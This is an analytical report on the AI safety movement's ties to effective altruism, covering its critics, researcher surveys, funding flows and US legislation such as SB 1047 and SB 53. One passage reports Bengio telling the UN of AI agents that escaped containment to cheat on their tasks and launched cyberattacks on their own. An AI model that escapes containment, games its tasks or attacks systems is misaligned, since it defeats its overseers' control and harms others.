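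Bengio is the most useful single case because he has explained why he took so long to accept the concern. In Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he says that for years he minimized his colleagues' arguments because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind when he saw from ChatGPT that the technology was much further along than he had assumed. He does not say that the rationalists put him off. His account is closer to the self-protection that Gieryn saw in scientists defending their autonomy, and it is believable because it is unflattering to him. If other researchers felt the same, more respectable founders would not have persuaded them much sooner.

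In November 2023, governments asked Bengio to lead a report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI, according to the journalist Lovely's introduction to an interview with him. The *International AI Safety Report* published its first full edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with more than 100 experts contributing. It covers loss of control alongside fraud, cyberattacks and effects on jobs. No government has commissioned a comparable report on molecular manufacturing.

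The endorsements became more urgent in 2026. In September, Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Later that month, Bengio told the UN Security Council about AI agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had launched cyberattacks on their own (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). In October, he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

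### The charge of distraction

Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and working conditions think talk of extinction takes attention from people AI already harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) adds that a focus on humanity's survival can seem neutral because nobody favours extinction. Politicians can endorse it without taking sides on who gains and who loses from AI, and large hypothetical numbers outweigh present harms that are harder to count.

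Bengio, who worked on the ethics of present systems before he turned to extinction risk, told Lovely that there is no need to choose between the two. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support him, at least on public concern. The word "hypothetical" has also become less accurate since the incidents of 2026, which involved actual AI agents and break-ins.

### TESCREAL

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the word "TESCREAL" for a group of movements that they consider one tradition. The initials stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (Mathur 2026, *P(doom)*). The first four are, roughly, hopes that technology will transform human beings or carry them into space.

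Gebru and Torres set out the full argument in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. One of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, popularized the word "transhumanism". Gebru and Torres argue that the later movements inherited this ambition and the habit of ranking people by intelligence. They say people from these movements then founded and financed the race to build AI that can do anything a person can. They also argue that the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction have the same origin, and that both make such AI seem important enough to excuse the harm done while building it. They would rather see engineers build limited systems for specific tasks, which others can test.

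An idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which Gebru's side uses too. Whether people can control a very capable machine is a technical question, and Hinton and Bengio reached their views on it as AI researchers. Objections to an idea's origins have more force on questions of value. A legislator might reasonably ask whether people who hope to replace or redesign humanity should choose which AI risks are acceptable. The two sides are closer on what to do than their tone suggests, since many people who fear extinction also oppose building very capable machines.

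Some critics attack the movement's conduct rather than its origins. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism a dangerous cult, citing Bankman-Fried's fraud and an $18.5 million country house near Oxford that an organization in the movement bought without telling most of its members. This is a serious complaint about the movement, but it is not evidence about what an AI system will do.

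Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, asks readers to imagine that governments had ignored aviation engineers and paid drone bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs might use drones to wipe out humanity. The comparison would have been fairer in 2009, because by 2026 AI researchers, the equivalent of the aviation engineers, were among those giving the warning.

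Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* says that rationalist and longtermist ideas are absurd and that it is troubling how many people who predict doom belong to these movements. It rightly treats the absurdity as a reason to trust the movements less, but not as proof that AI is fine.

### A closed community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a more careful criticism in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", also published in *First Monday* in 2024. They studied web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and standards for what counts as knowledge. Its members recruit people, fund them, publish them and judge their work, then move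 into companies and government. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling the community's findings from its convictions.

Transformer's reporting supports much of this. Researchers often post their work on LessWrong instead of sending it to a conference. People need the trust of existing members to join the more selective Alignment Forum, and a job in the field isn't enough. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy. Other scientists have compared research on scheming AI (systems that hide their real aims) to the ape-language experiments of the 1970s, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see.

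Safety researchers answer that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Reviewing in computer science is also poor, and overworked academics increasingly use chatbots to do it. These are good reasons to publish early online, as nearly all AI researchers do, but they do not explain why a field would avoid outside critics afterwards.

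The objection that the movement is a closed community weakens the warning itself more than any other objection to the movement, because such a community might have raised the alarm whatever it found. The best answer is that some people, such as Bengio, joined late and had something to lose.

### The dispute at the standards institute

In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some employees and scientists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the AI Safety Institute the agency was setting up. According to the sources, these staff feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the agency's objectivity.

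In April, the government confirmed Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety at the institute. Transformer later described him as head of safety at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The reported threats to resign are still based on VentureBeat's unnamed sources.

If the account is accurate, it is a good example of stigma by association, because Christiano's competence was hard to question. He had helped invent the training method, based on human ratings of a system's answers, that made ChatGPT usable. But staff could also have been worried about conflicts of interest, since Christiano had worked at OpenAI, had founded the organization from which the AI evaluator METR grew, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Christiano got the job despite the objections. No one in Drexler's circle ever held a comparable government job.

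### What AI researchers think

The newest survey suggests that concern is now widespread. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.), 35% of respondents said a slower pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 39% said a faster one would. The two surveys asked different questions, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a change.

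The earlier surveys are easier to compare.

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | 3% named extinction or a similar catastrophe as their greatest worry |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority |
| The same series, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 68% wanted more priority |
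| The same series, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% wanted more priority |

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) treat their 3% figure as a correction to the safety movement's focus on extinction. That figure seems to conflict with Grace and colleagues' finding that the median researcher gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the wording, that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad.

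Both results can be true. O'Donovan and colleagues asked people for the one thing that worried them most, and the answers varied so much that the most common, malicious use, made up only 10.6%. Another 4% named alignment and control. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% therefore shows that extinction is the top worry of few researchers, but it is weak evidence of how many take it seriously.

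Both surveys could also have attracted unrepresentative people. AI Impacts, which runs the longer series, has ties to the safety community. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who also sat on the 2009 panel, declined to take part in 2023 because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. In reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the invitation did not mention risk and that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. It also puts O'Donovan and colleagues' response rate at 4%, not 7.6%. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 7,595 started the survey, which gives the higher rate, but only 4,260 answers reached the final analysis, which gives the lower one.

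AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, but their support for doing something about it grew. They seem to have become more willing to call safety a proper subject for research without becoming much more afraid, at least up to 2023. This is consistent with the subject losing its stigma, but also with the simpler explanation that AI became powerful enough to need the work.

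AI safety research has grown from a very small base. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted about 30,000 papers on the subject from 2017 to 2022. The yearly number roughly quadrupled, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. The count also includes much work on reliability that is unrelated to extinction. Young researchers are now keener on the field than that share suggests. Applications to MATS, an AI safety training programme, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

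### Too close to the companies

By 2026 some of the sharpest criticism of the founding community came from people who share its fears. In his October essay, Bengio asked safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies. He acknowledged that they have information and resources nobody outside has, but argued that their work does not slow a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has an interest in their leaving, since LawZero, the non-profit laboratory he founded in 2025, wants to hire such people. It also offers them another place to work, and Canada and Germany have promised it more than $200 million.

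In November, Williams (2026) wrote in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take over the lead. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, which also published an attack on utilitarians at AI companies. Its author, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, the organization behind the extinction statement. He thus publicly opposes part of the movement that first promoted his organization's cause.

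The AI safety field does have ties to AI companies and to effective altruism. METR, which tests the companies' models, has hired from both the companies and effective altruist organizations. Mathur reports that Jaan Tallinn, an early funder of the field, owns a stake in Anthropic that could be worth billions and told people at the UN in September that he was "completely terrified" of the industry's direction. When an Open Philanthropy employee moved to Anthropic, a commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked how someone whose job was to evaluate the company's AI could accept shares in it. The employee had already conceded some risk of distorted incentives.

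A shareholder in an AI company loses money if the government halts the company's work, and so has a financial reason to play down the danger. A warning from a shareholder is therefore more credible than usual, and a reassurance is less so. The exception is a warning that helps the company, for instance by supporting rules that only large firms can afford to follow, or by presenting the company as more responsible than its rivals. Transformer calls the latter "safety-washing".

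### Is this nanotechnology again?

Up to 2009, the histories of nanotechnology and AI safety look alike. In both, a small group with ties to futurism and science fiction warned of a machine that nobody had built, and an expert committee set the warning aside in favour of nearer-term problems. After that they diverge. Chemists adopted the word "nanotechnology" and dropped Drexler's central fear. AI researchers broadened the term "AI safety" to cover much ordinary engineering, but some of the most eminent of them came to share the original group's central fear.

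The founders also kept their influence, unlike Drexler's circle. People with ties to effective altruism advise governments, hold senior posts at AI companies and still fund much of the research. Private wealth explains much of this. Chemists could exclude Foresight by keeping it out of a public programme, but nobody could exclude effective altruism this way because it had its own funders and did not depend on AI researchers' approval.

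The most important difference from nanotechnology is probably that researchers who had doubted AI saw it improve. Selman and Bengio both say this changed their minds. Nobody has built an assembler, so chemists never had to reconsider. If deep learning had stalled in 2012, the panel's scepticism might well still be the profession's official view, and Yudkowsky might be about as well known as Drexler.

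Scientists could still make a milder break, keeping the concern but dropping their ties to the movement. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo written for the movement's leaders, reports that some people already see it as a "legacy movement" that will fade as AI safety grows. Bengio and Hinton do not need the movement's reputation or money, and Williams wants others to lead. Unlike Drexler's opponents, these critics want distance from the movement because they think it has done too little about the danger.

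## How have funders responded to the association?

Effective altruists became AI safety's main funders when hardly anyone else would pay for it. Because they provided most of the money, the subject then became more closely tied to effective altruism.

Other funders were probably reluctant at first because of the subject of AI risk rather than effective altruism's bad name, since the movement was young and little known in 2015. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that ten years ago people found it "really weird" that anyone would care about AI risk. His organization answered that even a small chance of something so large deserved attention. If the association with effective altruism kept funders away, it did so later, after the subject had become respectable.

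### Who pays for AI safety?

Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of donors last updated in January 2025, quotes an estimate that the whole AI safety field spent less than that in 2017, about $9 million. By 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was giving about $46 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributed Jaan Tallinn's money, was the second-largest donor.

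The 2023 figures below come from that survey. The later figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund updated on 1 November. The shares are calculated from these figures.

| Funder | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $46 million | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | $0 | $250 million |
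| Longview Philanthropy | Not counted | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | Not counted | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | – | Not counted | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | $35 million | $64 million |
| Others | $4 million | $32 million | $138 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 57% | 72% | 54% |

These numbers are rough because some money appears twice, as Coefficient Giving also funds organizations that make grants themselves, and because the 2023 column leaves out smaller donors and uses a narrower definition of AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the organization's own totals for technical safety, security and building up the field: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026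 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. AI safety made up about 12% of everything Coefficient Giving had donated up to 2023. Smith reports that it is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, so AI safety's share is now about half.

The drop from 72% to 54% makes the field look more independent than it is. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also joined Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and is paying $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. But Coefficient Giving is becoming less dependent on the couple. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), other donors supplied over $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025.

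### The collapse of FTX

For most of 2022, AI safety seemed to have a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened that February and awarded an estimated $32 million to AI safety by August, about 70% of what Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2023. The grants included $5 million to Ought, which was building a research tool, and $250,000 for AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. The field had probably received at most $32 million from the fund by then, since the fund may not have paid every grant it announced.

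FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned the same day. According to a Reuters report relayed by ABI (2023), a bankruptcy institute, some university researchers never got the money they were promised, while others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* says that recipients had to return many of the grants made after 11 August. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's main organizations, paid the FTX estate $26.8 million to settle its claims. It also announced in *EV updates* that it would spin those organizations off, partly to decentralize the movement. The deadline for suing other recipients passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

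No funder from outside the movement replaced Bankman-Fried. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, more than half of the $53 million it had given since 2019. Several small grantmakers also started that year, but Tallinn was the main funder of one of them, Lightspeed Grants. The scandal did not cut off the field's money, because its remaining donors already belonged to the movement or were close to it, but it did make the field more dependent on them.

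### Pandemic preparedness as a second test

Bankman-Fried also paid for work on preventing pandemics, a risk that was already widely recognized in 2022. He backed Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group run by his brother Gabe. A political committee he funded spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who campaigned on pandemic prevention, in a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon. Flynn lost heavily in May 2022. The fraud at FTX was not yet public, so it cannot explain the defeat, but rival candidates had criticized the outside money.

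That November the lobbying group lost its leader and its main funder. A month later Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of its annual spending law. The act, which created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, had started as a bipartisan Senate bill whose sponsors did not need Bankman-Fried's help. His group had lobbied for a far larger sum, about $30 billion, but that had dropped out of the Democrats' spending plans before the scandal. A disgraced donor therefore seems to have done little damage to a cause that had its own supporters in Congress. AI safety had few such supporters in 2022, so an AI safety bill, had one been pending, might have fared worse.

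Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder tied to the movement, also increased its grants for biosecurity, including pandemic prevention, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. These figures don't show how other foundations responded.

### How donors protect their names

In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. It said its leaders were stretched too thin and wanted to focus on strategies they believed in more. The foundation made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff. The announcement did not list the causes, but commenters on *An update from Good Ventures*, a forum post about it, named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (whether AI systems could have moral standing).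 Some rationalist community projects also lost their funding.

Moskovitz explained his reasons at length in the comments, from which the forum has since removed his name. He said that he could not avoid responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise", and had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust others' judgement by default. He objected to the rationalists' habit of judging an idea apart from its holder's other opinions, because he thought it attracted people with fringe views. He had also seen the movement become less attractive to other funders, and thought this was related to its spread into ever more marginal causes. He wrote that work on digital minds hurt the "EA brand" by making people think of *Terminator*, but withdrew the remark, saying readers had misunderstood it. He thought "PR risk" described his reasons too narrowly, since they included limited time, stress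 and fear of political retribution.

So stigma by association was part of the decision but not all of it, and it worked inside the movement, where a donor at the respectable end cut ties to the stranger end. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, argued in the same discussion that the policy amounted to blacklisting a community. In a podcast summarised in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he went further, claiming that a project now had to be obviously safe for the donors' reputation because Open Philanthropy's staff had little chance to argue for exceptions. His own organization had lost money, and the podcast's hosts acknowledged that it was one-sided. Another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism concerned causes that Good Ventures was keeping, such as extinction risk from AI, so these cuts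 would be an odd way to avoid criticism.

The break did not last. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider funding work on digital minds, along with more right-of-centre work on AI policy. In 2026 Moskovitz agreed to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking scheme that Habryka announced. Eliezer Yudkowsky helps to evaluate the applications.

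Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that the old name suggested a single family's foundation when the organization was working with many donors, that people confused it with better-known organizations, and that "open" had promised more transparency than it could maintain as it grew. *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today* says that journalists had mistaken it for part of OpenAI and applicants had confused it with the Open Society Foundations. None of these reasons concerns effective altruism. Berger told Smith in 2026 that the movement's label "has a lot of baggage", but that his organization still funds much of the movement's infrastructure. The new name did not hide the connection, since Scribner described Coefficient Giving as "EA-linked" within a year.

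Funders have also taken precautions against particular accusations. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that it would normally give any shares it acquires by investing in AI or biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This makes it harder for critics to say that its policy work raises the value of its holdings. Astralis accepts no money from the major AI companies or their employees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant in October 2026 over the recipient's public statements, and it now consults a panel of outside organizations about disputed proposals.

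### Did other funders stay away?

The US National Science Foundation accepted a donor from the movement, Open Philanthropy, as a partner soon after the FTX scandal. It planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Drexler's circle, by contrast, had received nothing from the federal nanotechnology programme. The foundation's call for proposals covered "unknown unknowns", monitoring and reading a system's internal workings, so any computer scientist could apply without holding a view on extinction. The planned $10 million a year was only about 1% of the agency's computer science budget.

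The administration that attacked effective altruism in September 2026 also funds related research. That autumn, DARPA (the Defense Department's research agency) and the National Science Foundation were inviting American universities to apply for awards of about $1.5 million each to study how to interpret and control AI systems. Officials evidently distinguish the research from the movement, at least when the research has a technical name.

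In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, which became the AI Security Institute. The institute's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million for outside researchers. It has backers inside and outside the AI safety movement, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences (the foundation of Google's former chief executive) and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a specialist donor fund. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

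Company money has otherwise been small or slow to arrive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a $10 million fund in 2023 that now seems to be winding down. OpenAI offered another $10 million in grants that December. The much larger OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Companies also pay for their own safety teams. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* very roughly estimated that cost at $32 million a year across four firms.

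Private foundations are the main group of funders missing from AI safety. Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to the field in 2025 and expects to give $20 million in 2026, now under the name "Science of Trustworthy AI". The Navigation Fund, set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it would give $20 million a year but seems not to have done so. In July the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had attracted few new ones. Since then the German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years, but his foundation had been funding such work since 2023.

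Stigma could explain why the large traditional foundations are missing, but they may also think other funders already cover the subject. Berger gave Smith that reason for not spending more on American democracy, which he considers less neglected than other problems. Another foundation could say the same of a field where one donor spends $1 billion a year. Foundations seldom explain the grants they do not make, so it is hard to tell which reason applies. Moskovitz's remark about the movement's fading appeal is some evidence for stigma, because he was trying to recruit other donors, but he was also defending an unpopular decision.

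### The wealth of AI company staff

AI safety may receive much more money. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% of this a year, they would give about $37 billion, and 5% of that would match the total Manifund expects from AI safety donors in 2026. Many of the new donors would be employees who already worry about AI.

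Leicht, in *The Flood*, argues that the part of this money meant for politics could do harm. Only a handful of AI safety organizations in Washington can spend large sums, and they share a strategy of relying on state laws, allying with labour unions and child-safety groups, and rejecting federal bills that would override the states. New donors would have to fund this one strategy or stay out. Opponents can also easily name, attack and raise money against a small cluster of like-minded groups. Leicht cites a 2026 Democratic primary in New York, where the safety side and its industry opponents both spent heavily over Alex Bores, a candidate who favoured AI regulation. Bores lost, and Leicht says such fights frighten other politicians away from the subject. He wants many separate organizations, each able to talk to a different political camp, and would accept some quarrelling among them.

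An obvious objection to Leicht is that a coalition wins by concentrating its money, and that no AI law can pass without the unions and child-safety groups. Leicht takes this seriously but thinks that extra money achieves little once a few politicians have adopted a message. This is plausible, but it also weakens his case for building many new groups to absorb the money. His evidence of a backlash is also thin, because the winner in New York had been the favourite from the start, which makes Bores's defeat weak evidence of what the spending did. Leicht also admits to liking a federal bill that the existing groups fought, and a reader who disliked the bill would find the groups' unity less worrying.

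His least convincing claim is that no one would have a reason to lead the attack on safety money if it reached every political camp. A politician who refused the money could still win votes by denouncing everyone who took it. More organizations also wouldn't mean more independent donors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, already speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked groups, and 50 groups with the same few hundred funders would fit that description better than five. The Next Web makes the related point that the new philanthropy's money comes from the same few AI companies, whether through founders, employees or company budgets.

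## How has the effective altruist label been used in American lawmaking?

Effective altruist funders were paying for staff in Washington well before AI companies and their critics began spending heavily on elections. Opponents of AI safety proposals have attacked them as the work of effective altruists or "doomers" since at least 2023, and by early 2026 the defense secretary had done the same. Such attacks are much easier to find than a bill that failed because of the label.

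### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, with nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The three senators leading work on AI for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to build advanced AI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay for staff this way.

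David Skaggs, a former board chairman of Congress's ethics office, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and the leading AI companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Some AI researchers repeated the common complaint about distraction from present harms. They also feared that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial links to Open Philanthropy or its main donor.

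Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he added that fellows and hosts choose each other, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want a specific policy outcome. An August 2022 document found by Politico qualifies his claim about screening. In it, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also welcomed ideological diversity.

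"Hidden" seems too strong for the fellowships, since Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress also pay for congressional fellows. But a visitor to a senator's office would not have known who was paying the aide they met. Skaggs's remedy, full disclosure, would have done Horizon little harm.

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, published *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article reported that Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, and that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. This time the policy under suspicion was limiting sales of advanced chips to China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill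 giving American buyers priority for such chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped write it. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls.

The charges against the movement are not very consistent. In *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative lobbying group, accused effective altruists of wanting to hand victory to China, whereas the Examiner described them as quietly working to keep chips from China. Erwin also wrote that Blumenthal's licensing plan was the "brainchild" of the senator's fellow. That claim is unproven, as Blumenthal's spokesperson had told Politico that the senator made his own decisions and would not say whether the fellow was working on the plan.

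### Six measures

The table covers the main state and federal measures on severe AI risk from 2024 to August 2026. Two of them were attempts to stop states from regulating AI, so their supporters would have been the ones using the effective altruist label.

| Measure | Main sponsor | Effective altruism or "doomers" invoked against the safety side? | Other objections to the measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
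| California's SB 1047 (2024) | State senator Scott Wiener, Democrat | Yes, often | Vague duties; harm to start-ups and open models; rules based on a model's size | Passed, then vetoed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Wiener | Not a main objection | Harm to California's lead in AI | Enacted |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Assemblyman Alex Bores, Democrat | Not a main objection | AI rules should be national | Enacted |
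| Moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Senator Ted Cruz, Republican | Not a main argument | It put almost nothing in place of the state laws | Senate rejected it, 99–1 |
| Executive order against state AI laws (December 2025) | President Trump | Yes, by his adviser David Sacks a month earlier | It bypassed Congress | Issued, but weak without a statute |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | Representatives Jay Obernolte, Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat | Not a main objection; many safety advocates opposed the draft themselves | It overrode too many state laws | Still a discussion draft in July 2026 |

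California's AI bill SB 1047 is the best place to look for damage from the label. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, to undergo annual audits, and to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety formally co-sponsored the bill, as California allows outside groups to do. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that when someone posted a list of the bill's backers with ties to effective altruism, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things". Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* said that "doomers" funded by effective altruists led almost every group working on AI policy. The newsletter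 From the New World claimed that the Center for AI Safety, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, had drafted the bill "in all but name".

Tan's remark was public by July 2024, but the Assembly still passed the bill in August by 49 votes to 15 (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024), so the label did not deter many legislators. Some opponents also had other reasons to object. Google, Meta and OpenAI, which would have had to comply with the bill, argued that it regulated how companies develop models instead of the harm people do with them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, supported making developers more accountable but worried that the bill would harm models that universities and charities train together. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House,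 warned about lost innovation. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, described the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against it as the loudest but perhaps not the most influential.

In his veto message, California's governor, Newsom (2024), agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in risky settings. He did not mention effective altruism, but this is little evidence that the label played no part, because a governor would be unlikely to cite dislike of a bill's supporters as a reason for a veto.

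Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later to the day is better evidence (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The bill had the same author as SB 1047 and also covered only the most advanced models, so his objection to SB 1047's scope was probably not decisive. The main change was the burden on companies. SB 53 requires them to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, but it has none of SB 1047's audits. Legislators also cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million during its passage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

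Industry opposition softened accordingly. Anthropic, whose chief executive had called SB 1047 premature in June 2024, supported SB 53. Tech Policy Press reported that Meta called the bill a positive step and that OpenAI was "pleased". Several trade groups still asked for a veto. The head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, conceded that SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups, although Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had predicted in 2024 that venture capitalists would oppose such a bill whatever it contained.

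The comparison is imperfect because the sponsors also changed slightly. Encode, a youth-led group, sponsored both bills, but the Center for AI Safety, which had drawn most of the attacks in 2024, did not sponsor SB 53. Wiener may have learned to keep the center in the background. AI had also advanced between the two bills. Still, a lighter bill with mostly the same supporters passed, which suggests that cost and industry pressure were the main reasons for the earlier veto.

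The federal fight was over preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. Jones's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute lists the attempts. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws in the summer of 2025, congressional leaders failed to attach one to a defence bill in November, and Trump issued his order in December. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for preemption. The institute campaigns against preemption, but the votes are a matter of public record. A party cue cannot explain a vote in which nearly every senator of both parties took the same side. The margin probably overstates their agreement, since senators had little to gain from defending a provision that had already lost.

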